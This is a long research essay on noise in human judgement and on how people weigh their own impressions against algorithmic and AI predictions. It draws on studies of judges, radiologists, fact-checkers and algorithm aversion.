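In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Suppose ten probation officers each read the same hundred files. Some will rate nearly everybody as riskier than their colleagues do, which is level noise. Others will be average overall but unusually hard on, for example, drug users or people who seem arrogant, which is stable pattern noise. "People have judgment personalities," Kahneman said in *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. An officer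 may also rate the same unchanged file differently a month later. This is occasion noise, the only one of the three that includes mood. It also includes fatigue and the effect of whatever the officer has just read.

The squares of the three kinds of noise add up to the square of total noise, as Vasant Dhar explains in his review of the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books. If level noise is 3 points, stable pattern noise 4 and occasion noise 2, total noise is the square root of 9 + 16 + 4, or about 5.4. Removing the occasion noise would lower the total only to 5. Eliminating a small source of noise therefore makes little difference when the other sources are large.

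Occasion noise is the least defensible of the three kinds of noise in overrides. A stable pattern, such as being harder on drug users than the risk tool is, can reflect private information or a better reading of the file, because the officer may have noticed something the tool gets wrong. Occasion noise changes while the case stays the same, so it can't reflect either. Level noise can group a harsh officer's low-risk people with a lenient colleague's moderate-risk ones.

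### How far underwriters disagree

Kahneman's interest in noise began at an insurance company. Its executives wrote realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters set premiums for them. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes the measure as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. The executives expected a difference of roughly 10%, as between premiums of $9,500 and $10,500, but it was roughly 55%, as between $7,250 and $12,750.

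strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* gives 55% as the median difference for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who estimated the payout on identical claims. (Kahneman said 52% for the underwriters on the podcast.) When he and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgements would vary, the median answer was again 10%. An investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data found an average difference of 44%, according to Kahneman and Sibony's interview in McKinsey Quarterly. Judges do no better. Kahneman told Clearer Thinking about a study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by about four.

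A company can run this kind of test, which Kahneman calls a noise audit, without knowing any outcomes. At most one of two different premiums can be right, so when two underwriters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But the audits don't show how much of the disagreement comes from mood. Each underwriter priced each case once, so the gap between two of them mixes all three kinds of noise. To isolate occasion noise, the company would have to give the same underwriter the same file again after she had forgotten her first answer.

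### Unexpected football defeats

Courts don't hear the same case twice under the same conditions, so researchers look for events that could affect a judge's mood but have nothing to do with the defendant. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, used the results of Louisiana State University's football team, which has a devoted following throughout the state. They studied 9,234 young first-time offenders sentenced by 209 Louisiana judges between 1996 and 2012, in working weeks that followed Saturdays with or without a game.

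The study used betting odds to identify the games the team was expected to win. Given those odds, the result of a game should have been close to random. After an upset defeat, meaning a loss when the bookmakers had the team winning by at least four points, judges set sentences, including time on probation, that were 32 days longer, or 6% above the average of 514 days. They were no more likely to order custody. Neither upset wins nor defeats in evenly matched games had a clear effect, and the effect of an upset defeat had disappeared by the second week.

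Several checks suggest that the judges' own feelings were responsible. Upset defeats of five other well-known teams made no difference, and neither did the university's games in the following week. Judges who had been undergraduates at the university added 72 days after an upset defeat, while other judges added 11. That gap would be hard to explain if lawyers or defendants had been in the bad mood instead. Judging by the standard errors, though, the gap is only borderline significant.

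Mood may also introduce racial bias. Eren and Mocan found that Black defendants received about 43 extra days after an upset defeat, while white defendants received about 5. In other weeks, the two groups' sentences didn't differ after controlling for the offence and other facts. The difference in extra days is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level.

The main weakness is that the whole period included only 14 upset defeats, which were followed by 781 sentences. The 95% interval for the overall effect runs from about 6 to 58 days. A similar claim, that college football wins help the party in power at elections, drew a criticism that also applies here. Researchers who re-examined that claim in The Journal of Politics Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* worried that the result was a chance finding, because the statistical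 power was low and journals would probably not have published a null result. They had no complaint about the design.

Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, used far more data and found a much smaller effect. Immigration judges' asylum grant rate was 1.4 percentage points higher the day after their city's professional football team won than the day after it lost. Federal district judges were 0.6 percentage points less likely to impose a prison sentence after a win, but only if they were born in the state where they lived.

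The headline sample of 1.5 million decisions is somewhat misleading, since most of them did not follow a football game. The 2019 draft of *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* bases its football result for asylum on about 22,000 Monday decisions. With a grant rate of 39%, that sample gives a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The effect appeared only among applicants without a lawyer. Chen and Loecher take this as a sign that a lawyer makes the judge concentrate on the case, which is plausible, but they could also have found it by splitting the sample until some subgroup showed an effect.

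### Parole rulings before and after meals

The most famous result in this field is also one of the least secure. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on parole and similar requests over 50 days. A snack break and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

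Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then take the easy option of refusing. They didn't measure mood, and Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* acknowledges that they couldn't tell whether eating or resting made the difference.

The interpretation holds only if prisoners with stronger cases did not tend to come first. Danziger and colleagues thought the order was effectively arbitrary, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge knew nothing about the next case when calling a break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and disagreed. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they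 controlled for having a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner argues that a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore leave more of the favourable ones for afterwards, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session. Glöckner simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, takes cases in random order and plans ahead only in this way. The share of favourable rulings still fell over a session from well above the average of 36% to almost nothing.

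Glöckner's illustration probably overstates the problem somewhat. He calculates that with five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones would still fit into the session. These figures imply that case lengths had a standard deviation of about two minutes, but the real standard deviations were about five. With the real spread and the same bell-shaped distribution, the gap would narrow to about 32% versus 48%. He did get similar results with a more realistic, skewed distribution. It is also uncertain how well judges could guess the length of the next case. When he assumed they could not, the decline shrank to roughly 15%, and it appeared only because he dropped the last 5% of cases from each session, as Danziger and colleagues had, and assumed that successive rulings were slightly correlated.

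Case order could still have some effect of its own. But scheduling and legal representation could account for much of the pattern, so the drop from 65% to zero is not a reliable estimate of how much hunger or tiredness affects a judge.

### Hot days and asylum decisions

Kahneman gave heat as an example of occasion noise in 2021, saying that judges are more severe on hot days. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian had reported this in 2019, from 207,000 American asylum cases. The grant rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10°F rise in outdoor temperature, even though the judges sat in air-conditioned buildings.

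Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the original paper's data. The data paired the immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas. Applicants had withdrawn or abandoned more than a quarter of the cases, so no judge had ruled on them. The table shows how the estimate changed.

| Cases analysed | Change in grant rate per 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
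|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–2004 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Spamann's corrections, 2000–2004 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Heyes and Saberian's correction, leaving out Chinese applicants | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| Spamann, 1990–2019 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

Heyes and Saberian (2022) replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*. They accepted several of the corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". That claim depends on leaving out Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. Many of them had applied under special rules for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion.

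In *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, Roodman (2025) sided with Spamann. Judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as much as about anyone else, which would be unexpected if the special rules had left them little discretion. One judge never granted asylum to a Chinese applicant, while another did so 90% of the time. Roodman also checked Heyes and Saberian's second result, that heat reduced grants of parole in California in 2012–15, and found that it had almost no effect in the next four years. He concluded that the original findings came from publication bias or some similar filtering of results.

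Heat may matter in other courts. Roodman lists studies that found harsher outcomes on hot days in Texas and India, and one from Australia that found essentially no effect. Chen and Loecher report that immigration and federal district judges are harsher on days with bad weather, but Spamann found no convincing effect of any kind of weather on either group. Chen and Loecher also cite Uri Simonsohn's finding that admitted students were more likely to enrol if they had visited the university in bad weather, but that weather influenced the students' choices, not an official's assessment of them.

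### How mood could change a judgement

Mood could make a person more or less lenient with everyone. Eren and Mocan cite experiments in which people who were angry about one thing became more ready to blame someone for something else, usually without realising it. The longer sentences in Louisiana fit this explanation.

Mood could also change what a person notices and how much they trust a first impression. In experiments by Joseph Forgas, which Eren and Mocan also cite, people who felt low spent more time on other people's bad qualities. An interviewer in this state might form a worse impression of the same applicant and be surer of it. This would harm overrides more than general severity would, because it would move some applicants below others who are no better. Most of these experiments date from the 1990s, before psychologists began repeating well-known studies in many laboratories at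 once, so they deserve only moderate confidence.

The evidence that tiredness makes people careless is weaker than is often assumed. When 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on mental depletion with 2,142 participants, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Glöckner compares this with the drop in the parole study, equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations. Real work may be more tiring than a laboratory task, and doctors seem to prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as a clinic session goes on, but that may also be because different patients come at different times of day.

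If tired people do fall back on the easy option, an algorithm changes what that option is. A tired judge with no advice may refuse parole, while a tired officer looking at a risk score may just accept the score. Fatigue would then lead to fewer overrides, which would raise accuracy where most overrides lower it.

### How much of the loss mood could explain

Football has a small effect compared with the other noise in the same courts. An extra 32 days in the 8.5% of cases that followed an upset defeat adds noise with a standard deviation of about 9 days. Louisiana sentences for simple battery alone had a standard deviation of 194 days, though some of that variation reflects real differences between the cases.

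The asylum courts offer a cleaner comparison. After adjusting for nationality, city and other facts, Spamann estimates that the grant rates of judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of leniency differ by more than 20 percentage points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. A football win instead of a loss moves the grant rate by 1.4 points, or 0.7 either side of the midpoint. Because the variances of independent influences add, even 20 influences as strong as football would together contribute less than a twentieth as much variance as the differences in severity between judges.

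This calculation could still understate the effect of mood, because a football result is only one influence on it. Chen and Loecher also mention family problems, traffic jams and ill health, which they could not observe. An average across judges also misses any influence that makes some of them harsher and others more lenient. Total occasion noise could be much larger than the part anyone has traced to a cause.

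In the earlier example, adding a noisy impression to a score with equal weight lowered validity from 0.500 to 0.434. Noise made up three-quarters of the impression's variance. If mood caused a tenth of that noise, which seems generous given the court figures, removing its effect would raise validity to only 0.437, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. Removing all the noise would recover all of the loss. The finding that models of bail judges' own decisions did better than the judges also concerns inconsistency of every kind, so it doesn't show that mood was the cause.

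All this assumes that mood affects overrides about as much as it affects decisions people make unaided. The Louisiana, Israeli and asylum judges had no algorithmic prediction to override. Seeing a prediction might reduce the effect of mood, since it could give people a fixed starting point. But the effect might be larger if people override mostly in doubtful cases, because Chen and Loecher argue that irrelevant influences matter most when a judge is almost indifferent between the options.

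Their federal district judges are a partial exception, because sentencing guidelines gave them a recommended range based on the offence and the criminal record, though that range is not a prediction. The mid-Atlantic bail judges did see an algorithm's recommendations, and their release rates fell by more than 5 points for several shifts after a shocking case. This is closer to a direct measurement of occasion noise in overrides, and the effect is several times as large as that of a football result, but it may have come from fear of blame as much as from mood. Mood is therefore a poor explanation for most of the accuracy that overrides lose. Kahneman's premise that impressions are noisy doesn't depend on mood, because the disagreement between people is enough to support it.

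### Whether machines are free of noise

A points score or a fitted equation gives the same answer whenever it is given the same case. Relihan reports that Kahneman said this of algorithms: "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output." But today's large language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a model asked twice about the same defendant may recommend release the first time and detention the second.

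If a language model recommends detention on 70% of tries at the same case, two tries will disagree 42% of the time. If each verdict were instead the majority of nine tries, two verdicts would disagree only about 18% of the time, for the same reason that averaging several psychologists' ratings made them more accurate. An operator can set the model to pick the most likely word every time, but rewording the case file without changing its facts may still change the answer. An organisation that replaces its underwriters with a language model should therefore give the model the same noise audit.

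A fixed rule gives consistent results only if people enter the facts consistently. Federal probation officers score the items of the risk assessment themselves, so if an officer judges a man's drug use more harshly on a bad day, the total will be higher even though the formula is the same.

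## How people weigh their own impression against a model's prediction

A person whose judgment had no random variation could still lower a model's accuracy by giving its prediction the wrong weight. To measure that error, researchers need to know the right weight, which they usually calculate with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

### The Bayesian benchmark

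Suppose 20% of the patients a hospital sends for a chest X-ray have fluid in the lungs. Before anyone reads a patient's X-ray, the odds of fluid are 1 to 4. A radiologist reads the X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so her reading multiplies the odds by 4. A model also gives this patient a 50% chance, so its evidence multiplies the odds by 4 too. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply her odds by 4 again, which gives 4 to 1, or a chance of 80%. The combined estimate is higher than 50% because each estimate is well above the 20% she started from.

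"Independent" has a narrow meaning here. Among patients who have fluid, and separately among those who don't, her reading must be no guide to the model's output. That is unlikely if she and the model have the same image. If both estimates rest on the same faint shadow, the model's 50% adds nothing, and she should stay at 50%. The general rule is

odds given both = odds given her own evidence × L

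where L is how many times likelier the model's output is for patients with fluid than for patients without it, counting only patients who look the same to her.

Ignoring the overlap can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model predicts 30%. Because that is above the base rate of 20%, treating it as independent evidence would multiply her odds by 1.7 and raise her estimate from 50% to 63%. But if the prediction already reflects everything she noticed and something more, the right estimate is the model's 30%.

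### How the weights go wrong

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from this rule by putting a weight on each term:

log(odds given both) = d × log(odds given own evidence) + b × log(L)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has both weights at 1 and uses the correct L.

People who are overconfident in their own signal treat their evidence as stronger than it is, so d is above 1. This does harm when they have to weigh their belief against a model's prediction, but not when they make a yes-or-no call alone, because a belief of 80% leads to the same call as a belief of 70%.

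Neglect of the model means reacting too little to its output, so that b is below 1. (Agarwal and colleagues count it as neglect whenever b is below d. By that standard, an overconfident person neglects the model even if she gives its output exactly the right weight.)

A person double counts when their evidence overlaps with the model's but they use the L that would apply if the two were independent.

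Someone whose only error is neglect moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing the model's prediction never makes her decisions worse. Double counting can make them worse, as in the example where she raises her estimate to 63% instead of lowering it to 30%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows, in a general model, that an informative prediction can lower the quality of people's decisions when they misjudge the overlap.

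### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues looked for these errors in 227 professional radiologists, who read X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, used only the image. To judge accuracy, the study counted a finding as present if five chest specialists at another hospital gave it an average probability above 50%.

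For the two main radiological findings, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have reached 0.88. Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to its output but did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history lowered their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

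The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI assigned a finding a probability near zero, seeing the prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate. They also became less accurate in cases where, without the AI, they had been confident that nothing was there.

Neglect alone could explain the small gains but not the losses. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the weighting equation. In the version that fit the data best, radiologists double counted the shared evidence and gave a weight of only 0.26 to the AI and 0.88 to their own evidence. A radiologist with these weights who starts at 50% and sees the AI's 30% would go up to about 53%. Her neglect makes the double-counting error much smaller, but she still moves in the wrong direction. If she starts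 at the base rate of 20% and the AI's output is 2%, she goes down to about 13%, which is an improvement, though accepting the 2% would have been better.

The researchers also checked whether the losses occurred where double counting should cause them. In about a quarter of the readings, someone who double counts would move in the right direction without overshooting, and there the AI reduced the average error by 0.095, compared with an overall average of 0.22. In another 52%, they would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 23%, they would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042.

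This is good evidence for double counting, but it depends on a difficult estimate. Nobody can observe what a radiologist saw in an X-ray, so the researchers had to assume that her reported probabilities captured whatever she and the AI had both picked up. The right answers also came from specialists' opinions, because no definitive test exists for most of these findings. The results held up when the researchers defined the right answers in several other ways, and when they used only the cases on which the specialists clearly agreed.

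Radiologists can also give an AI's prediction too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI's suggested rating for each of 40 mammograms and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Help from the correct suggestions must explain some of the gap, but the gap would probably have been much smaller if these radiologists had given the AI as little weight as Agarwal's did. They may have relied on it more because they saw a category instead of a probability, so they couldn't tell a doubtful suggestion from a confident one.

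### Members of the public and true-or-false statements

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a related experiment on fact-checking and found a different error. They asked 1,501 people to each judge 30 statements, written from Wikipedia pages, as true or false. Participants saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web, which the AI could not.

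Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. But they did worse than the AI when it was confident (a probability below 33% or above 69%) and better when it was unsure. When the AI's probability was 50%, and following it was no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

Participants were much too confident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence would have made participants 2.2 percentage points more accurate. Correcting only their overconfidence would have gained 1.7 of those points, while correcting only their neglect of the AI would have gained 0.1. Double counting hardly mattered, because people's own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for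 true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua feared recruiters would. They spent about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. The effect on the quality of their own evidence was small.

The table shows how differently the two groups treated a piece of evidence that should move someone from 50% to 70%, using the weights estimated in each experiment and ignoring any overlap. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8.

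| | Belief after own evidence | Belief after the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 70% | 70% |
| Radiologists | 68% | 55% |
| Fact-checkers | 80% | 66% |

The radiologists and the fact-checkers both gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists judged their own evidence about correctly but underweighted the AI's, while the fact-checkers took the AI's evidence nearly at face value but overweighted their own.

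Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. In Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring adds that radiologists make these assessments so often that they learn how far to trust their own judgement. The claim about distrust is less convincing, because only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, and about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. If they did distrust the AI, most of them were unaware of it or didn't say so.

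The design of the experiments may explain as much as who took part in them. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer next to the AI's probability after every statement, so they had many chances to learn how reliable the AI was. They could also have learned how reliable they were themselves, yet they stayed overconfident. The radiologists had fifty examples of the AI's output to study beforehand. The AI also had the same main evidence as the radiologists, while the fact-checkers could look things up, which accounts for the difference in double counting. No experiment has yet given professionals and amateurs the same task, so the authors' explanation remains a hypothesis. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studied AI advice given as recommendations instead of probabilities, also found neglect of the AI, so that error isn't limited to radiologists.

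These errors lower accuracy more when the AI is better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time. They then predicted that people who saw its probabilities and had the final say would be right 83.0% of the time, more than three points less than the AI alone. This assumes that people would respond to any given probability as the participants had in 2024. With GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 74.1% for people with the AI and 73.3% for the AI alone, so overrides slightly raise accuracy with the older model. People might learn to defer more to a better model, which would reduce the loss.

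### The same weight in every case

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with about the same weight every time. They should change the weight from case to case if they know something relevant about some cases and nothing about others.

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a planner always averages the forecast with her own estimate. She has no extra information about the first product but guesses 140, so she raises the forecast to 120 without good reason. For the second, she knows that a customer has just ordered an extra 100 units, so she estimates 200. She should use that estimate, but averaging gives her only 150. By always averaging, she relies on the software too little when she has no extra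 information and too much when she does.

In an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that averaging one's own prediction with the algorithm's raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants could see which facts the algorithm used, though not how it combined them. This helped them work out what the algorithm was missing, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which cut error by 34%.

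These results complicate Kahneman's premise that people override too often. The planner changes one forecast needlessly but changes the other too little, so telling her to override less would improve the first and worsen the second. Averaging every time would also produce many small, groundless adjustments, the kind that did worst in the sales-forecasting data. But the participants were doing an unfamiliar task online, and experienced planners may be better at recognising when they have genuinely new information.

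### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did with AI's help. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with AI generally did better than people without it, so the typical result fell between that of people alone and that of AI alone, as Snijders had also said of purchasing managers.

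The benchmark is a little too strict. If people and an AI are equally accurate, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with the higher score. This would matter most when their accuracy is close, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The result depends more on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. The combination tended to beat both when people alone had outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI had outperformed people. We should expect this if people favor their own view in both situations, because doing so does little harm when their view is usually the better one. People who are better at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. The meta-analysis supports Kahneman on the predictions he was talking about, which are those an algorithm already makes better than people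 do.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results depended on the kind of task, with losses when people made a decision and significantly better results when they created something, such as a text or an image. MIT Sloan's account of the research lists creative work with generative AI among the most promising uses of human-AI collaboration. A writer can keep the good paragraphs of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest, whereas a judge must either release or detain a defendant. But far fewer of the experiments involved creating content, so the result for those tasks is less certain. All of the experiments also predate current models, which outperform people at many more tasks.

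*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives a similar division from theory. In its model, whether assistance helps depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the worker's. For some combinations of the two, the worker with AI performs better than either alone. For others, seeing the AI's prediction makes the worker perform worse, or the organisation would do best to let the AI decide alone.

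People can have useful information to add even when they get poor results working with AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which drew on over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, groups that mixed medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. People and machines tended to make different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. But nobody in these groups saw the AI's answer and decided whether to override it. A rule pooled the diagnoses, much as the formula in the radiology study would have raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88. In both studies, the people had useful information, and using a formula to combine it with the AI's predictions worked well.

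### Doctors with language models, and a screening trial

Early results for doctors using language models resembled those for radiologists. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors chose what to ask the model, so some may have missed good advice because they never asked for it, not because they rejected it.

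A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was more encouraging. It tested 92 doctors on what to do next for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment or order another test. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone, though the true difference from GPT-4 alone could be several points either way. The cases also required doctors to weigh risks and patients' wishes, so there was less of a single right answer for them to override. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors who matched it might not match a model from late 2026.

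Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians made their own decisions and had to reconsider them only when the tool flagged a specific problem, so they didn't have to blend a probability with their own impression. Advice in this form may be easier to use well, but the study didn't compare it with other ways of presenting the same advice.

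The largest recent trial, reported in full by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Besides giving radiologists its assessment, the AI produced a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read a mammogram.

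This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it. But the trial had no arm in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so the 80.5% could be higher or lower than the AI would have achieved without human override.

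## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The radiologists who gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved might have treated a colleague's second opinion the same way. The experiment didn't include colleagues' opinions for comparison, so we can't tell whether the radiologists distrusted the AI or just preferred their own reading. Explaining the AI better might reduce overrides if distrust of the AI is the cause, but probably not if people prefer their own view to anyone else's.

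Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than equally good or worse human judgement. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from people. Because both definitions compare an algorithm with a person, a small adjustment towards an algorithm's advice can reflect aversion, appreciation or neither. Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units, software forecasts 140, and she settles on 110, a quarter of the way to the software's figure. If she would have settled on 110 whoever gave the advice, she shows neither, though she may well be overconfident. If she would have gone to 125 for a colleague with the same record as the software, she is averse to the algorithm. If she would have gone only to 105 for that colleague, she appreciates it.

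Many researchers define algorithm aversion more loosely, as any preference for one's own forecasts over those of a more accurate model. Some of the apparent contradictions in this research come from this looser definition.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked 361 people to act as a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about each of several real former students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a mixture of grades, reputation and early career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw the results of their own forecasts, the model's or both in 15 practice cases, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine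 their pay for ten more students, with no option to mix the two.

The model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' results, while the participants' forecasts correlated only 0.16. Even so, people who had seen how the model performed were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, including those who had just seen it forecast more accurately than they did. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people similarly reluctant to use their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

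Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Their confidence in themselves stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person who makes the same mistake. The experiments didn't match the mistakes, but the model's were smaller on average, which makes the contrast more striking.

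But people expected far more of the model than of themselves to begin with. In the largest airline experiment, participants with no experience of the task thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17. The true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results estimated 15 for it, and people who had seen their own results estimated 8 for themselves, so both estimates fell by about half. Some of the lost confidence in the model therefore looks like a sensible correction of an inflated expectation. Their choice of forecaster is harder to defend, because the model was still more accurate, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

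In four of the five experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. The other experiment is a better test of aversion because its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it, so the effect isn't only a preference for one's own forecasts. But people chose the model more often when the alternative was someone else's forecasts than when it was their own, and this time they did lose some confidence in the human after seeing the human's errors.

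A change in the pay rule also shows the effect of overconfidence. When forecasts could earn money by being within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of within 5, people were more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often. Their confidence in the model hardly differed.

### A model that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018), 288 people predicted school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told them the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

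The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People seem to have wanted some influence over the result but not to have needed much.

People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, but only because more of them used it. A third experiment separates the two effects, because the researchers assigned people to methods at random in the first round. Those who had to use the model unchanged did significantly better than those who could change it freely, and about as well as those who could change it by up to 10 percentiles. In the second round, when people picked a method themselves, the average errors were as follows:

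| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model with limited adjustments | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Discretion therefore helped a lot compared with a model that most people would refuse to use. It did not help, and could reduce accuracy, compared with a model that everyone had to follow, as Kahneman would have predicted. The first comparison applies to a company selling a forecasting system to reluctant customers, and the second to a company that can require its staff to use one.

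Most attempts to reduce aversion have probably had smaller effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on such attempts, found an overall effect size of 0.23, which is usually considered small.

A further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,014 people, reveals more about aversion itself. Some participants could replace their own forecasts with the model's, and others with an earlier participant's. The researchers told both groups that the replacement forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

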